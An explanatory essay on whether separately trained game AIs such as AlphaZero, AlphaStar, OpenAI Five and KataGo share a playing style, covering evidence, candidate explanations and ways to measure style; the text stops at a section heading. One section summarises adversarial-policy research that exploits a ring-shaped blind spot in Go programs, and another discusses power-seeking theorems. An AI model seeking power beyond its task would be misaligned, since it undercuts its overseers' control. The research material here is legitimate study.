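In mid-2018 OpenAI Five could beat strong amateurs at a simplified version of Dota 2, according to the blog post *Thoughts on Esport AIs*. The rules left out invisibility, summoned creatures, a powerful monster called Roshan, and the wards that let a team watch distant parts of the map. OpenAI lifted the most important restrictions for a match in August but limited the choice of heroes to 18, out of more than a hundred in the full game. At that event OpenAI Five easily beat a team from the audience and then played three games against professionals. Later versions were much stronger, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues,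 2022) lists OpenAI's 2019 system among the superhuman players of competitive games.

During the August match, gwern noted in the Reddit thread *OpenAI Five Benchmark* that the system concentrated heavily on the early game, and suggested that humans might win by enduring its initial rush in return for a later advantage. When another user asked whether the early focus could just be optimal play, gwern conceded that it could and found the question hard to settle, but saw some evidence of a flaw, partly because the training method should make very long-range planning hard to learn. Many viewers then saw the bots struggle to follow a coherent strategy in the middle and late stages of the third game.

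If OpenAI Five rushed because it had not learned to play a long game, rushing was a weakness. It would count as style only if slower plans would have worked about as well for OpenAI Five and it still usually attacked early.

OpenAI Five's aggression has little to do with AlphaZero's sacrifices, which often paid off only many moves later. It looks more like that of the January 2019 AlphaStar, whose Stalkers also had to do their damage before the opponent could prepare. People called both systems "relentless", as gwern later noted. Both also had physical advantages that would make anyone's attack hard to withstand. A viewer in the Reddit thread described OpenAI Five disabling enemies the instant they appeared, before a trained human could have reacted. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* adds that each of OpenAI Five's networks immediately saw everything its teammates saw, while human teams have to talk.

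OpenAI Five learned from self-play alone to switch heroes between the paths across the map in a way that humans had taken years to work out and professionals had only recently adopted. But OpenAI's engineers wrote in its combinations of items and skills, and they used shaped rewards, which reward progress as well as winning. A list of OpenAI Five's habits would need to exclude the ones its engineers chose.

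### Poker and Stratego

In 2019, Facebook's poker program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em with no limit on bets. Each player receives two private cards and can *fold*, giving up the hand and anything already bet on it. Barba writes that Pluribus folds more often than amateurs do, and in particular whenever it holds a two. The claim about twos sounds too sweeping to take literally, but folding often makes sense because a player at a table of six has the best hand only about one time in six.

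Pluribus's folding is evidence of an AI style only if it folds more than the professionals it beat. Folding more than amateurs isn't enough, because strong human players also fold weak hands. Novices, Barba explains, get carried away by what a hand might become. Barba does suggest such a difference between Pluribus and professionals, saying that humans vary the hands they play to confuse opponents, while Pluribus is more predictable about which hands it plays and gains more by avoiding bad hands than it loses by giving away information.

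A player can be predictable about which hands to play and still randomise the bets that follow. Good poker requires some randomising, because if a player bet heavily only with strong hands, opponents would fold to every heavy bet. Pluribus also did not adjust to its opponents' habits, such as bluffing too often. It worked out which cards they might hold and looked for a plan that would be hard for them to play against whatever their strategy.

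"Relentless" is a poor description of Pluribus. A poker player who applied pressure in every hand would lose money, and Pluribus often folded. Calling it relentless because it made few mistakes would only describe its strength rather than its style. The contrast with AlphaStar is even sharper because, as Barba points out, a StarCraft player has to predict what the opponent is doing and adapt to it.

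In the board game Stratego, neither player can see which of the opponent's pieces are strong. Wang and colleagues put its game tree, the branching set of all possible games, at 10^175 times the size of Go's. DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego system, comes from research on methods that are hard to exploit even in games that large. A player that is hard to exploit has to bluff in Stratego, because if it only ever advanced with strong pieces, the opponent would know to avoid them. Bluffing therefore results from the hidden pieces, as it does from the hidden cards in poker, and would not show that DeepNash shares a style with AlphaZero, which plays games where nothing is hidden. It would begin to look like a style if DeepNash bluffed more often, or with different pieces, than human experts who were about as hard to beat.

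### Odd moves in lost positions

Style as defined here doesn't include weaknesses, but they are still relevant to the claim. If separately built systems fail in the same way, they probably have something in common that could also affect their good moves.

Several systems have played strangely when they were likely to lose. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo misjudged Lee's 78th move and still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent after replying. By move 87 that estimate had fallen sharply, and AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves that ended at move 101. The commentator David Ormerod called them typical of programs that use its kind of tree search. OpenAI Five's third game in August 2018 looked similar. gwern cites a commentary that describes the bots making a huge number of outright errors and having trouble even moving their units sensibly.

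OpenAI Five did not use tree search during play, so Ormerod's explanation cannot cover both systems. Maximising the chance of winning might explain both collapses, because when nearly every move loses, the estimates no longer separate sensible moves from silly ones. Humans also try long shots, as Lee did late in the fifth game, but they usually choose moves that an opponent could answer wrongly. One game from each system is too little evidence to show that the programs collapse in the same way.

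### A blind spot that several Go programs share

The evidence for a common weakness is much stronger within Go. Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it could query KataGo's network but had no access to the network's internals.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often does not collapse until one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game.

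Wang and colleagues tested their adversarial program against several strengths of KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against a version that did not search, and 95.7 per cent of games against one that used 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate is already much stronger than the best humans. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the program still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move.

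The same weakness exists in programs that other teams trained. The adversary, which trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but amateurs can beat the adversary, so it would be expected to win almost no games. People do better because they can adapt its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also beat Leela Zero. Others have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

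KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against an updated KataGo that used 32 visits per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the updated program at 4,096 visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained adversary, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. No later published test appears to have found a defence that stops new adversaries.

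The ring weakness is better documented as a common trait than anything in the two systems' tactics. It recurs in separately trained programs, researchers have measured it over thousands of games, and much weaker humans do not share it. But this evidence comes only from Go, and the programs share a training method as well as the game's rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest that training with a population of agents, as in AlphaStar's league, might produce more robust players.

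Evidence from other games is anecdotal. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* reports that OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota bot was unbeaten in official matches, until OpenAI made it public and amateurs found several reliable ways to defeat it, including unusual choices of items. The post predicts that any such system will lose to some strange strategy, because training gives it good plans without the ability to make new ones. It also suggests that humans would probably fail in the same way if anyone could search for their blind spots as thoroughly. A fair test would be to train adversaries against strong programs in several games and check whether ordinary human players can beat them.

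### The evidence game by game

| Game | Described trait | Source | Verdict on a common style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (AlphaGo) | Calm against people, wild in self-play | Barba; American Go E-Journal | Weakens it: the label changes with the opponent |
| Go (Leela Zero) | Slightly more tension than modern professionals | Cerioli and colleagues | Weak support, and only within Go |
| Shogi (AlphaZero) | King in the centre, against theory | Silver and colleagues | Weakens it: AlphaZero valued king safety in chess |
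| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | Heavy focus on the early game | gwern | Some likeness to AlphaStar, little to AlphaZero; possibly a flaw |
| Poker (Pluribus) | Folds often, does not adapt to opponents | Barba | Weakens it: "relentless" hardly applies |
| Stratego (DeepNash) | Bluffing | Argument from the rules | Neutral: hidden pieces require it of any strong player |
| Go (several programs) | Blind spot for ring-shaped groups | Wang and colleagues; Tseng and colleagues | A shared weakness, not a style, and known only in Go |

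## Why separately trained systems might come to play alike

At least six explanations could account for a resemblance between systems that learned different games, and several may be true at once. Under some of them, the resemblance would come from strong play in general, or from the people watching, rather than from AI. The explanations imply different conditions under which the resemblance would disappear, so experiments could distinguish them.

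### Reward for winning, not for margin

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar learned mainly from wins and losses, and none of them got a larger reward for winning by more. This matters a lot in Go, where games end with a score.

Suppose a Go player must choose between two moves. Move A wins by half a point with probability 0.99. Move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.95. A loss costs 20 points in either case. The expected margins are:

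- A: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.295 points
- B: 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18 points

A player who wants the largest margin chooses B, while one who wants the best chance of winning chooses A and looks timid to anyone counting points. After AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that it "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than the size of the margin (VentureBeat, 2017).

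*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that rewarding the margin would have its own drawback, since an unlikely huge win could outweigh a likely narrow one. For example, a move C that wins by 60 points with probability 0.3, and otherwise loses by 20, has an expected margin of 4 points. This is higher than move A's expected margin, even though C usually loses.

The best evidence comes from Go on a 9 by 9 board. The program SAI can aim for a high score, while Leela Zero aims only to win. *SAI* (2019) describes an experiment in which two strong amateurs examined 20 games won by each program. They put SAI's average winning margin at 16.0 points and Leela Zero's at 6.3. They found no suboptimal moves by SAI in 18 of its 20 wins, and none by Leela Zero in 11 of its 20. Leela Zero won more games overall, so its narrow margins were not a sign of weakness. However,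 SAI and Leela Zero are different programs, so their goals may not be the only reason for the gap.

The reward makes AlphaGo cautious, as in the choice of A over B, but also indifferent to its margin of victory. When a win is certain either way, AlphaGo has no reason to keep its extra points or to throw them away. Redmond's complaint about points lost late in the game fits indifference better than caution. In such positions the move depends on the network's habits, so the reward leaves room for a style without determining it.

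Chess has no final score, but material serves a similar purpose. A system that learns only from results should value a rook only for its help in winning, as Lai said of AlphaZero. The same should hold for units in StarCraft. But Stockfish and human champions also play to win, and they still count material because they can't estimate their winning chances exactly and material is a convenient substitute. The reward therefore explains AlphaZero's sacrifices only in combination with an estimate of winning chances good enough to replace counting material.

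This explanation also doesn't predict relentless play. A system that estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent gains almost nothing by pressing harder, and professionals noticed the opposite of relentlessness in AlphaGo. Okun, reporting from the 2017 match against Ke Jie, writes that professionals thought a version of AlphaGo with a three-stone head start might play slowly and give its opponent ample chances to catch up.

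Engineers could test this explanation by retraining a system on the same game with the same network, changing only the reward so that it increases with the margin of victory. If the explanation is right, slack moves in won positions should disappear. In chess, a bonus for surviving pieces should make sacrifices rarer. None of the other explanations predicts that changing the reward alone would have these effects.

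### High skill leaves fewer viable strategies

Most ways of playing lose to strong opponents. If only a few work at the highest level, separately trained systems could end up playing alike simply because they are all very good.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) illustrated this idea with a spinning top in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. Height on the top represents strength, and the width at each height represents the variety of strategies that are about equally strong but beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to nearly everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

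To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues start with a table of results between many players. They compute a *Nash equilibrium*, a mixture of players that no single player in the table can beat on average. They group the players in this mixture into the first cluster, remove them from the table, and repeat the process with the rest until no players are left. A cluster's place in this order indicates its strength, and the number of players in it gives the width.

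"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that the middle must be extremely wide in long games. Suppose each player can pass n bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies can be produced by some set of strategies in the game. In the proof, each strategy encodes its own identity number in its early moves and reads its opponent's number the same way. Both strategies then look up which of them should win and play to bring about that result. On a full Go board each player can pass at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Nobody trying to win would play this way, and the proof does not show whether the top is narrow.

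The evidence for a narrow top is experimental. For each of eight small games, including Connect Four and Go on boards of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, Czarnecki and colleagues made about 1,000 players from standard search programs. They varied how far the programs searched and their random seeds, and included players that tried to lose. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top. Results from 900 agents in AlphaStar's league showed the same pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found the largest clusters at middling ratings.

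These results give limited support for a narrow top in chess or StarCraft:

- The experiments included neither chess nor Go on a full board.
- Random seeds supplied much of the variety among the players. Seeds matter less when a program searches deeply, so some of the narrowing may come from the way the researchers made the players.
- The AlphaStar data describe AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. The earliest agents sit at the bottom partly because every later agent trained to beat them.
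- Even in 3 by 3 Go, the strongest level still contained several strategies.
- Some games widen towards the top. In Blotto, players secretly divide their forces among several fields, and the best strategy mixes many arrangements at random. A tiny version of poker behaved similarly.

The clusters also depend only on who beats whom. Two players with the same results against everyone could still choose very different moves, so a narrow top doesn't guarantee a common style. And the picture describes each game separately. For AlphaZero to resemble AlphaStar, the strategies that survive in chess would also have to resemble those that survive in StarCraft, which needs a separate argument.

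If skill alone produced the resemblance, the shared trait should become stronger as ratings rise. It should also be equally common in neural programs, hand-tuned programs and humans of the same strength, which would make the behavioural reading false. Observers' accounts of chess count against this explanation. Stockfish was far stronger than any human but did not play like AlphaZero, while Kasparov, who was much weaker than Stockfish, recognised AlphaZero's style as his own.

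### Shared training methods and network designs

Systems trained separately can still share a design. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo follows AlphaZero's method. Its most important additions make learning faster. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board.

Self-play could give separately trained systems the same traits because each one learns mostly from positions that its own habits lead to. If a system misjudges some kind of position, its opponent does too, because it is playing itself, so the mistake is never exploited. The best evidence that separately trained systems can acquire the same trait this way is that several Go programs misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The weakness remained when the network architecture was changed, which suggests that it comes from self-play,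 or from Go itself, rather than from the network design.

Self-play might also affect which moves a system learns to prefer. Its opponent has learned the same tricks, so the system rarely gains from traps that work only on weaker players. People face opponents of many strengths and can owe part of their success to such traps. This difference could make systems trained by self-play look unusually patient and consistent, but that is a conjecture.

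AlphaZero and AlphaStar have less in common than two Go programs do, and even the agents in AlphaStar's league built very different armies. Still, during the January 2019 broadcast, gwern wondered whether AlphaStar's one loss had the same cause as earlier "delusions" in AlphaGo and OpenAI Five.

The training method may also matter less as systems get closer to perfect play. In simulated learning on their tables of results, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a few of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled among strategies, but groups above a critical size nearly always reached the best ones. Different training methods could therefore produce similar play if they all reach the best strategies, but could produce different habits if they stop earlier.

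Researchers could test whether the training method affects playing style by training some systems in several games through self-play and others to the same strength by another method, such as learning only from recorded games. A trait that comes from the method should appear in the systems trained that way, whatever the game. It should also appear early in training, while the systems are still weak, whereas a trait that comes from high skill should appear late.

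### Advantages of control

In a real-time game, a person needs time and attention to give each order. A program can give precise orders quickly without tiring, so it can choose units too demanding for most people to use well.

For example, a unit with a longer range than its pursuer can fire, step back while its weapon reloads, turn, and fire again. Players call this *kiting*. If the unit is fast enough and the timing is right, the pursuer may never land a blow. Hardly anyone can do this well for long with dozens of units, each with its own reload time.

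In the thread where gwern was following the broadcast, a commenter called hyperforce used this explanation to link AlphaStar's ranged units to the long-range heroes that OpenAI's system favoured. The comparison is plausible, but hyperforce gave no counts. Most Protoss fighting units attack from a distance, and OpenAI's engineers limited which heroes their system could choose. A fair comparison would check how often professionals pick ranged units from the same options. The January agents also didn't always rely on Stalkers. gwern's list of results includes one win over TLO with Carriers, large ships that launch small fighters, and another with many Disruptors, which fire a slow but powerful explosive charge.

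Fast control also didn't guarantee that AlphaStar's army was in the right place. When MaNa won the exhibition game, another viewer in the thread wrote that AlphaStar could not handle repeated raids by units dropped from a flying transport.

Superior control could explain why AlphaStar resembles OpenAI Five, but not why either would resemble AlphaZero. Chess pieces go exactly where the players put them, and AlphaZero's opponent Stockfish doesn't tire either. If control is the cause, the shared trait should appear only in real-time games and fade as engineers tighten the limits on speed and accuracy. People should also acquire it if software handles their units. For example, a strong human strategist should start to build more ranged units if a program does the kiting.

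### Keeping options open and closing the opponent's

A more general proposal is that strong systems tend to keep many useful actions open to themselves and leave their opponents few. Almost every game involves a choice of actions, so this tendency could connect the way AlphaZero boxes in the opposing king with AlphaStar's raids.

#### Mobility in general game-playing programs

Mobility has a long history in *general game playing*, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, describes a program that works out from the rules how to score a position. Earlier versions had come first and second in the first two annual competitions. One of its main ingredients is *control*, a player's relative number of moves:

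C = (own moves − opponent's moves) / (largest total number of moves)

The program estimates the denominator from sample positions. It also estimates a payoff P, from 0 to 100, and the probability T that the game ends at this point. The value of a position is then

v = T × P + (1 − T) × [w × (50 + 50C) + (1 − w) × P]

The weight w depends on how steadily control and payoff change from one position to the next. Control can count for a lot early in a game because T is small, but payoff outweighs it near the end.

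In chess, the program found nothing that consistently predicted the payoff, so its evaluation measured only control. It expressed control mostly in terms of the pieces on the board, with weights of 0.097 for a queen, 0.092 for a rook, 0.042 for a bishop, 0.039 for a knight and 0.004 for a pawn. This is close to the order that human players use, and the program reached it only by comparing how many moves the pieces give a player.

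Clune's result may also help explain AlphaZero's sacrifices. If material is valuable largely because it provides mobility, a player who gives up a pawn for active pieces is trading a proxy for mobility for mobility itself. The weights are averages over positions sampled from random play, so in a particular position a trapped rook may be worth less than an active knight.

In Othello and Chinese Checkers, however, the program found no stable features that predicted control, so it used the payoff alone. Mobility may still matter in those games, but this method could not produce a useful score from it. Clune's scoring method beat a simple alternative in all five games he tested, by 100 points to 0 in chess and 59 to 41 in a checkers variant. He acknowledges that the alternative was poor for chess. The trials also tested the method as a whole, so they don't show how much control contributed.

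Clune's dissertation (2011) still treats mobility as one of the three most important elements of a game, along with payoff and termination. Counting options was one successful approach to unfamiliar games, but there were others. Finnsson and Björnsson's CadiaPlayer won the 2007 and 2008 competitions with a tree search guided by simulated games.

#### Empowerment

A count of moves can be misleading, because many moves may have the same effect. *Empowerment* counts differences in outcome instead. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the original definition as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of actions to the state that follows:

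empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures how much an observer learns about the actions from seeing the resulting state.

When actions have fixed results, the formula becomes simple. Each sequence leads to exactly one state, so the mutual information equals the entropy, or unpredictability, of the resulting state. Entropy is highest when every reachable state is equally likely, and an agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Empowerment is then

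log(number of reachable states)

An agent that can reach eight different states has an empowerment of 3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 8. *Empowerment* (2013) gives the same result for eight states that the agent's sensors can tell apart.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example that shows how empowerment differs from mobility. If an agent has 100 actions that all have the same effect, its empowerment is zero, although a count of its moves would be 100. If one of the actions has a different effect, the agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is log 2.

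In chess, a player's own moves do not fix the position several turns later, because the opponent moves in between. To calculate empowerment, a researcher would have to assume how the opponent replies or treat the replies as random, and different assumptions would give different values. Empowerment also does not distinguish good positions from bad ones, so a player who can reach 30 losing positions has more empowerment than a player who can reach only one position, even if it is a win.

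#### The theorem on optimal policies and power

The best-known mathematical argument that agents keep their options open comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study *Markov decision processes*, models with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

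R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over many possible reward functions, so a state has high power if an agent could do well from there for many different goals.

Suppose an agent can go left to one place or right to a choice of two, and it stays wherever it ends up. The three places carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which can be arranged in six ways. In four of them the 3 is on the right, so going right is optimal if later rewards count heavily.

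The theorem generalises this under two conditions. First, the futures open after action a must contain a copy of those open after action b, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every future after b into one after a. Second, the agent must be able to reach the states in either set of futures only by taking a or b, or an equivalent action, at this point. Then, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour a as favour b, where a permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states. A related result shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of possible endings.

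These results require a finite number of states, full knowledge of the current state, and a policy optimal for its reward. StarCraft players cannot always see their opponent, and neither AlphaStar nor AlphaZero plays perfectly. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to less ideal cases, but leave showing this to later work.

The main obstacle to applying the theorem is that AlphaZero has only one goal. The theorem compares permutations of a reward function, and in chess most permutations would reward arbitrary positions instead of checkmate. Even if most of these goals favour keeping options open, the goal of checkmate may not. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection more generally in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writing that an agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". An involution is a permutation that swaps states in pairs.

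Turner and colleagues show that, in the average-reward setting, most permutations of a reward function favour avoiding a state from which nothing else can follow, such as the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. Checkmate is a clear exception, because a chess player with a mate in one should play it even though it ends the game and all of the winner's options.

Later results do not remove this obstacle:

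- *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the count. In a small example with four resting places, avoiding one particular place is optimal for at least three quarters of the permutations, rather than at least half. This still leaves open which permutation describes a given agent.
- *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument, under some assumptions, to trained agents in new situations. It works by changing the agent's goal in ways that would not have altered its rewards in training. AlphaZero plays matches at the game it trained on, where the reward for checkmate is not open to change.
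- *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the available options, so the tendency predicts little. It predicts more when an agent can gain near-absolute power. A chess move that frees a rook but exposes the king is hard to rank, while the end of "Risky rooks", where Black could barely move, comes closer to near-absolute power.

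A player with a fixed goal may still have a reason to keep its options open, because it doesn't yet know which continuation will turn out best. Suppose the value of each continuation is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the player will learn these values before choosing. The expected value of the best of n continuations is then n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Each extra option adds less than the last, and near-copies of an existing option add almost nothing.

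Why a system would limit its opponent's options needs a separate explanation. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when power-seeking policies take power away from other agents. The reason is simpler in a two-player game, where the opponent's loss is the player's gain and an opponent with fewer good replies is more likely to make a mistake.

If uncertainty is the cause, a system choosing between two about equally good moves should usually pick the one that leaves it more useful actions or its opponent fewer. This preference should weaken as the system searches further and becomes more certain of the result. The other explanations give no reason to expect this weakening.

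### Human influence

People can make AI systems look alike through the data they supply or the words they use.

AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began by learning to predict human experts' moves, so habits they share may come from humans. AlphaStar's strength depended on human data, but nobody has shown that this data gave it a habit also found in other AIs. Human data also can't explain a similarity to AlphaZero, which trained without any.

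People can describe every system, including AlphaZero, in the same words. Once they have called AlphaGo "relentless", they may expect the next system to be relentless too and notice the moments that fit.

Observers also disagree about which differences matter. gwern noted that most viewers were unimpressed by AlphaStar's win over TLO but impressed by its win over MaNa, while gwern had the opposite reaction. gwern thinks people exaggerate small differences in skill between human players, because "to a sheep, other sheep look very distinct". Similarly, people may see many playing styles among human champions and only one among AIs because they know the humans better.

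To test this, researchers could remove the players' names from AI and human games, match the games for strength and winning margin, and ask commentators to describe them. If commentators used "relentless" equally often for both, but more often for the AIs once the names were restored, the likeness would come from how people describe AIs. To test the effect of training data separately, researchers could train AlphaStar on recordings of players with a different style and see whether its habits changed to match.

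### Predictions compared

| Explanation | Best evidence so far | Where the shared trait should appear | What should remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for winning, not for margin | Leela Zero's narrower wins in the *SAI* experiment | Systems rewarded only for the result | A reward that counts margin or material |
| Fewer strategies at high skill | Smaller clusters near the top in Czarnecki and colleagues | All very strong players, including humans | Comparison with equally strong players |
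| Shared methods and designs | The blind spot that Wang and colleagues found in several Go programs | Systems trained the same way, even early in training | A different training method at the same strength |
| Advantages of control | The preference for ranged attackers in StarCraft and Dota 2 | Real-time games only | Human limits on speed and accuracy |
| Open options for oneself, few for the opponent | Clune's chess evaluation, built entirely from relative mobility | Choices between about equally good moves in many games | Deeper search, which reduces uncertainty |
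| Human influence | AlphaStar's dependence on human games; loose use of "relentless" | Systems with human data, or any system whose name observers know | Different training data, or games without names |

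## How playing style is measured within one game

Most of the tests proposed above need a way to measure style, and the established methods work within a single game. One is to train a program to recognise individual players. Another is to compare what two players do in situations both have faced.

### Recognising chess players from their moves

In *behavioural stylometry*, a program identifies a player from moves alone, much as a scholar might identify an author from prose. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built such a program for chess. It receives 100 games by an unnamed player and has to pick that player from thousands of candidates, for each of whom it has another 100 games. It works in four steps:

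1. A neural network turns each of the player's moves into 320 numbers, using the board before and after the move.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, combines the moves of one game into a list of 512 numbers, the game vector.
3. The program averages the player's game vectors to get a player vector.
4. It names the candidate whose player vector points in the direction closest to that of the unnamed player.

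The network learned from 63.7 million fast games by 16,181 players on the website Lichess, none of them above a middling club standard. At each training step it received 20 games from each of 40 players. Let y be the vector of one game and c(k) the average vector of player k. The similarity between them is S(k) = w × cos(y, c(k)) + b, where the network also learns the numbers w and b. Training reduces

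−S(true player) + log Σ exp S(k)

where the sum runs over all 40 players. This pulls each game towards the average of the person who played it and pushes it away from the other 39. Nobody tells the network what style is, so it uses whatever separates the players.

With complete games and 2,844 candidates, the program identified the right player 98 per cent of the time. Much of this accuracy comes from the opening, because players memorise opening moves and repeat them. A simple method that recorded only five opening moves per game scored 93 per cent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the game from move 15 onwards. The simple method fell to about 24 per cent, while the program still scored 86 per cent. It did just as well on players whose games it had never trained on. With 41,184 candidates, its accuracy was 54 per cent, where a random guess would almost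 never succeed.

To check that the program was not just sorting people by skill, they also ran it on groups of players whose ratings were within 100 points of each other. It scored between 92.5 and 100 per cent in every group. Rating alone could not have produced these scores, but they can't be compared directly with the 86 per cent because the groups had only 19 to 522 players, which makes the task easier.

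### Recognisable habits and style

Comparing players with equal ratings does not fully separate style from strength. Of two players rated 1900, one may attack well and misplay endgames while the other does the reverse, and the program could recognise either from recurring mistakes. Style here means only a preference among about equally good moves. A stricter test would use a strong engine to discard all positions with one clearly best move, and all clearly bad moves, then check whether the program could still recognise the players from the remaining moves.

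The player vectors also reflect skill. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the program on 408 highly ranked players among 2,157 such players, it identified them correctly 31 per cent of the time from move 15 onwards. Adding thousands of amateurs to the pool barely changed this rate, because the program hardly ever confused the two groups.

The drop from 86 to 31 per cent is consistent with fewer ways of playing surviving at high skill. It may also be due to differences in the data, since the network had trained on amateurs, and the top players' games were often faster and came partly from another website. A network trained only on highly ranked players did even worse, at 11 per cent, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues attribute to its smaller training set.

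Openings still affect measurements of style when the program is given only later moves. On a test with 232 players, a network trained only on moves from move 15 onwards scored 39 per cent. The main network scored 99 per cent on the same late moves, probably because it had learned which middlegames follow from which openings. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided one person's games as White by the first move, king's pawn or queen's pawn, the two sets were on average as far apart as the games of two different people. A player who changes openings can therefore look like someone else, even if their judgement in later positions has not changed.

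The distance between two player vectors is also hard to interpret. It does not show whether one player sacrifices more often or restricts the opponent more, the habits at issue in the claim about AlphaZero.

### Playstyle Distance

*An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) introduces *Playstyle Distance*, which directly compares the choices of two players. It uses a recording of each player that lists the game screens and the action the player chose at each one. It doesn't need labels such as "aggressive" or knowledge of the rules.

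Playing styles are hard to compare directly because two players of a video game rarely see exactly the same screen. Lin and colleagues therefore train an encoder, a neural network that assigns each short run of screens to one of 2²⁰ (about a million) discrete states. It is trained to reconstruct the screens from the state and to predict the player's action, which favors keeping details that matter for the choice and dropping the rest.

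The measure then keeps only the states that both players visited, normally at least twice each. For every such state s, it works out how often each player chose each action a. With buttons or other separate actions, the distance between the players in that state is

D(s) = √( Σ (π_A(a|s) − π_B(a|s))² )

where the sum runs over the actions. The Playstyle Distance is an average of these values, weighted half by how often A was in each state and half by how often B was:

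d(A, B) = ½ Σ f_A(s) D(s) + ½ Σ f_B(s) D(s)

Here f_A(s) is the share of A's screens that fall in state s, counting only states that both players visited.

Suppose two players share two states and can either fire or dodge:

| | A's screens | A fires | B's screens | B fires | D(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 30 | 80% | 20 | 50% | 0.42 |
| State 2 | 10 | 100% | 20 | 0% | 1.41 |

In state 1, the players differ by 0.3 on firing and by 0.3 on dodging, so D is √(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.42. In state 2, they always do opposite things, so D is at its maximum, √2. The average D is 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.67 when weighted by A's screens, and 0.92 when weighted by B's. The Playstyle Distance is the mean of these two averages, about 0.80. To identify an unknown player, a researcher computes this distance to every candidate and picks the closest one.

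The result depends heavily on how coarse the states are. Lin and colleagues tested this in a racing game, TORCS, with five computer drivers that aimed for different speeds:

| Number of possible states | Drivers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2⁸ | 69% |
| 2¹⁶ | 90% |
| 2³² | 85% |
| 2⁶⁴ | 66% |
| Raw screens | 20% (chance) |

If the states are too coarse, the measure compares choices made in different situations, but if they are too fine, the players share few states. The distance is undefined when players share no states, so the measure cannot compare a chess player with a StarCraft player.

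Playstyle Distance doesn't account for whether an action is good or bad either. In another TORCS test, five drivers differed only in how much random noise Lin and colleagues had added to their steering and acceleration, and the measure distinguished them 81 per cent of the time. Most people would call the noisiest driver clumsy rather than say it had its own style. The measure also treats any two different actions as equally far apart, so steering left while accelerating is as far from steering left while coasting as from braking in reverse.

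Human drivers were easier to recognise. In a second racing game, six people agreed to keep to consistent habits, such as driving on the grass or drifting round corners. The measure identified them 93 per cent of the time by how they used a speed boost, and more than 99 per cent by each of the other three habits. But they were following instructions, and ordinary players may be less consistent.

### Playstyle Similarity

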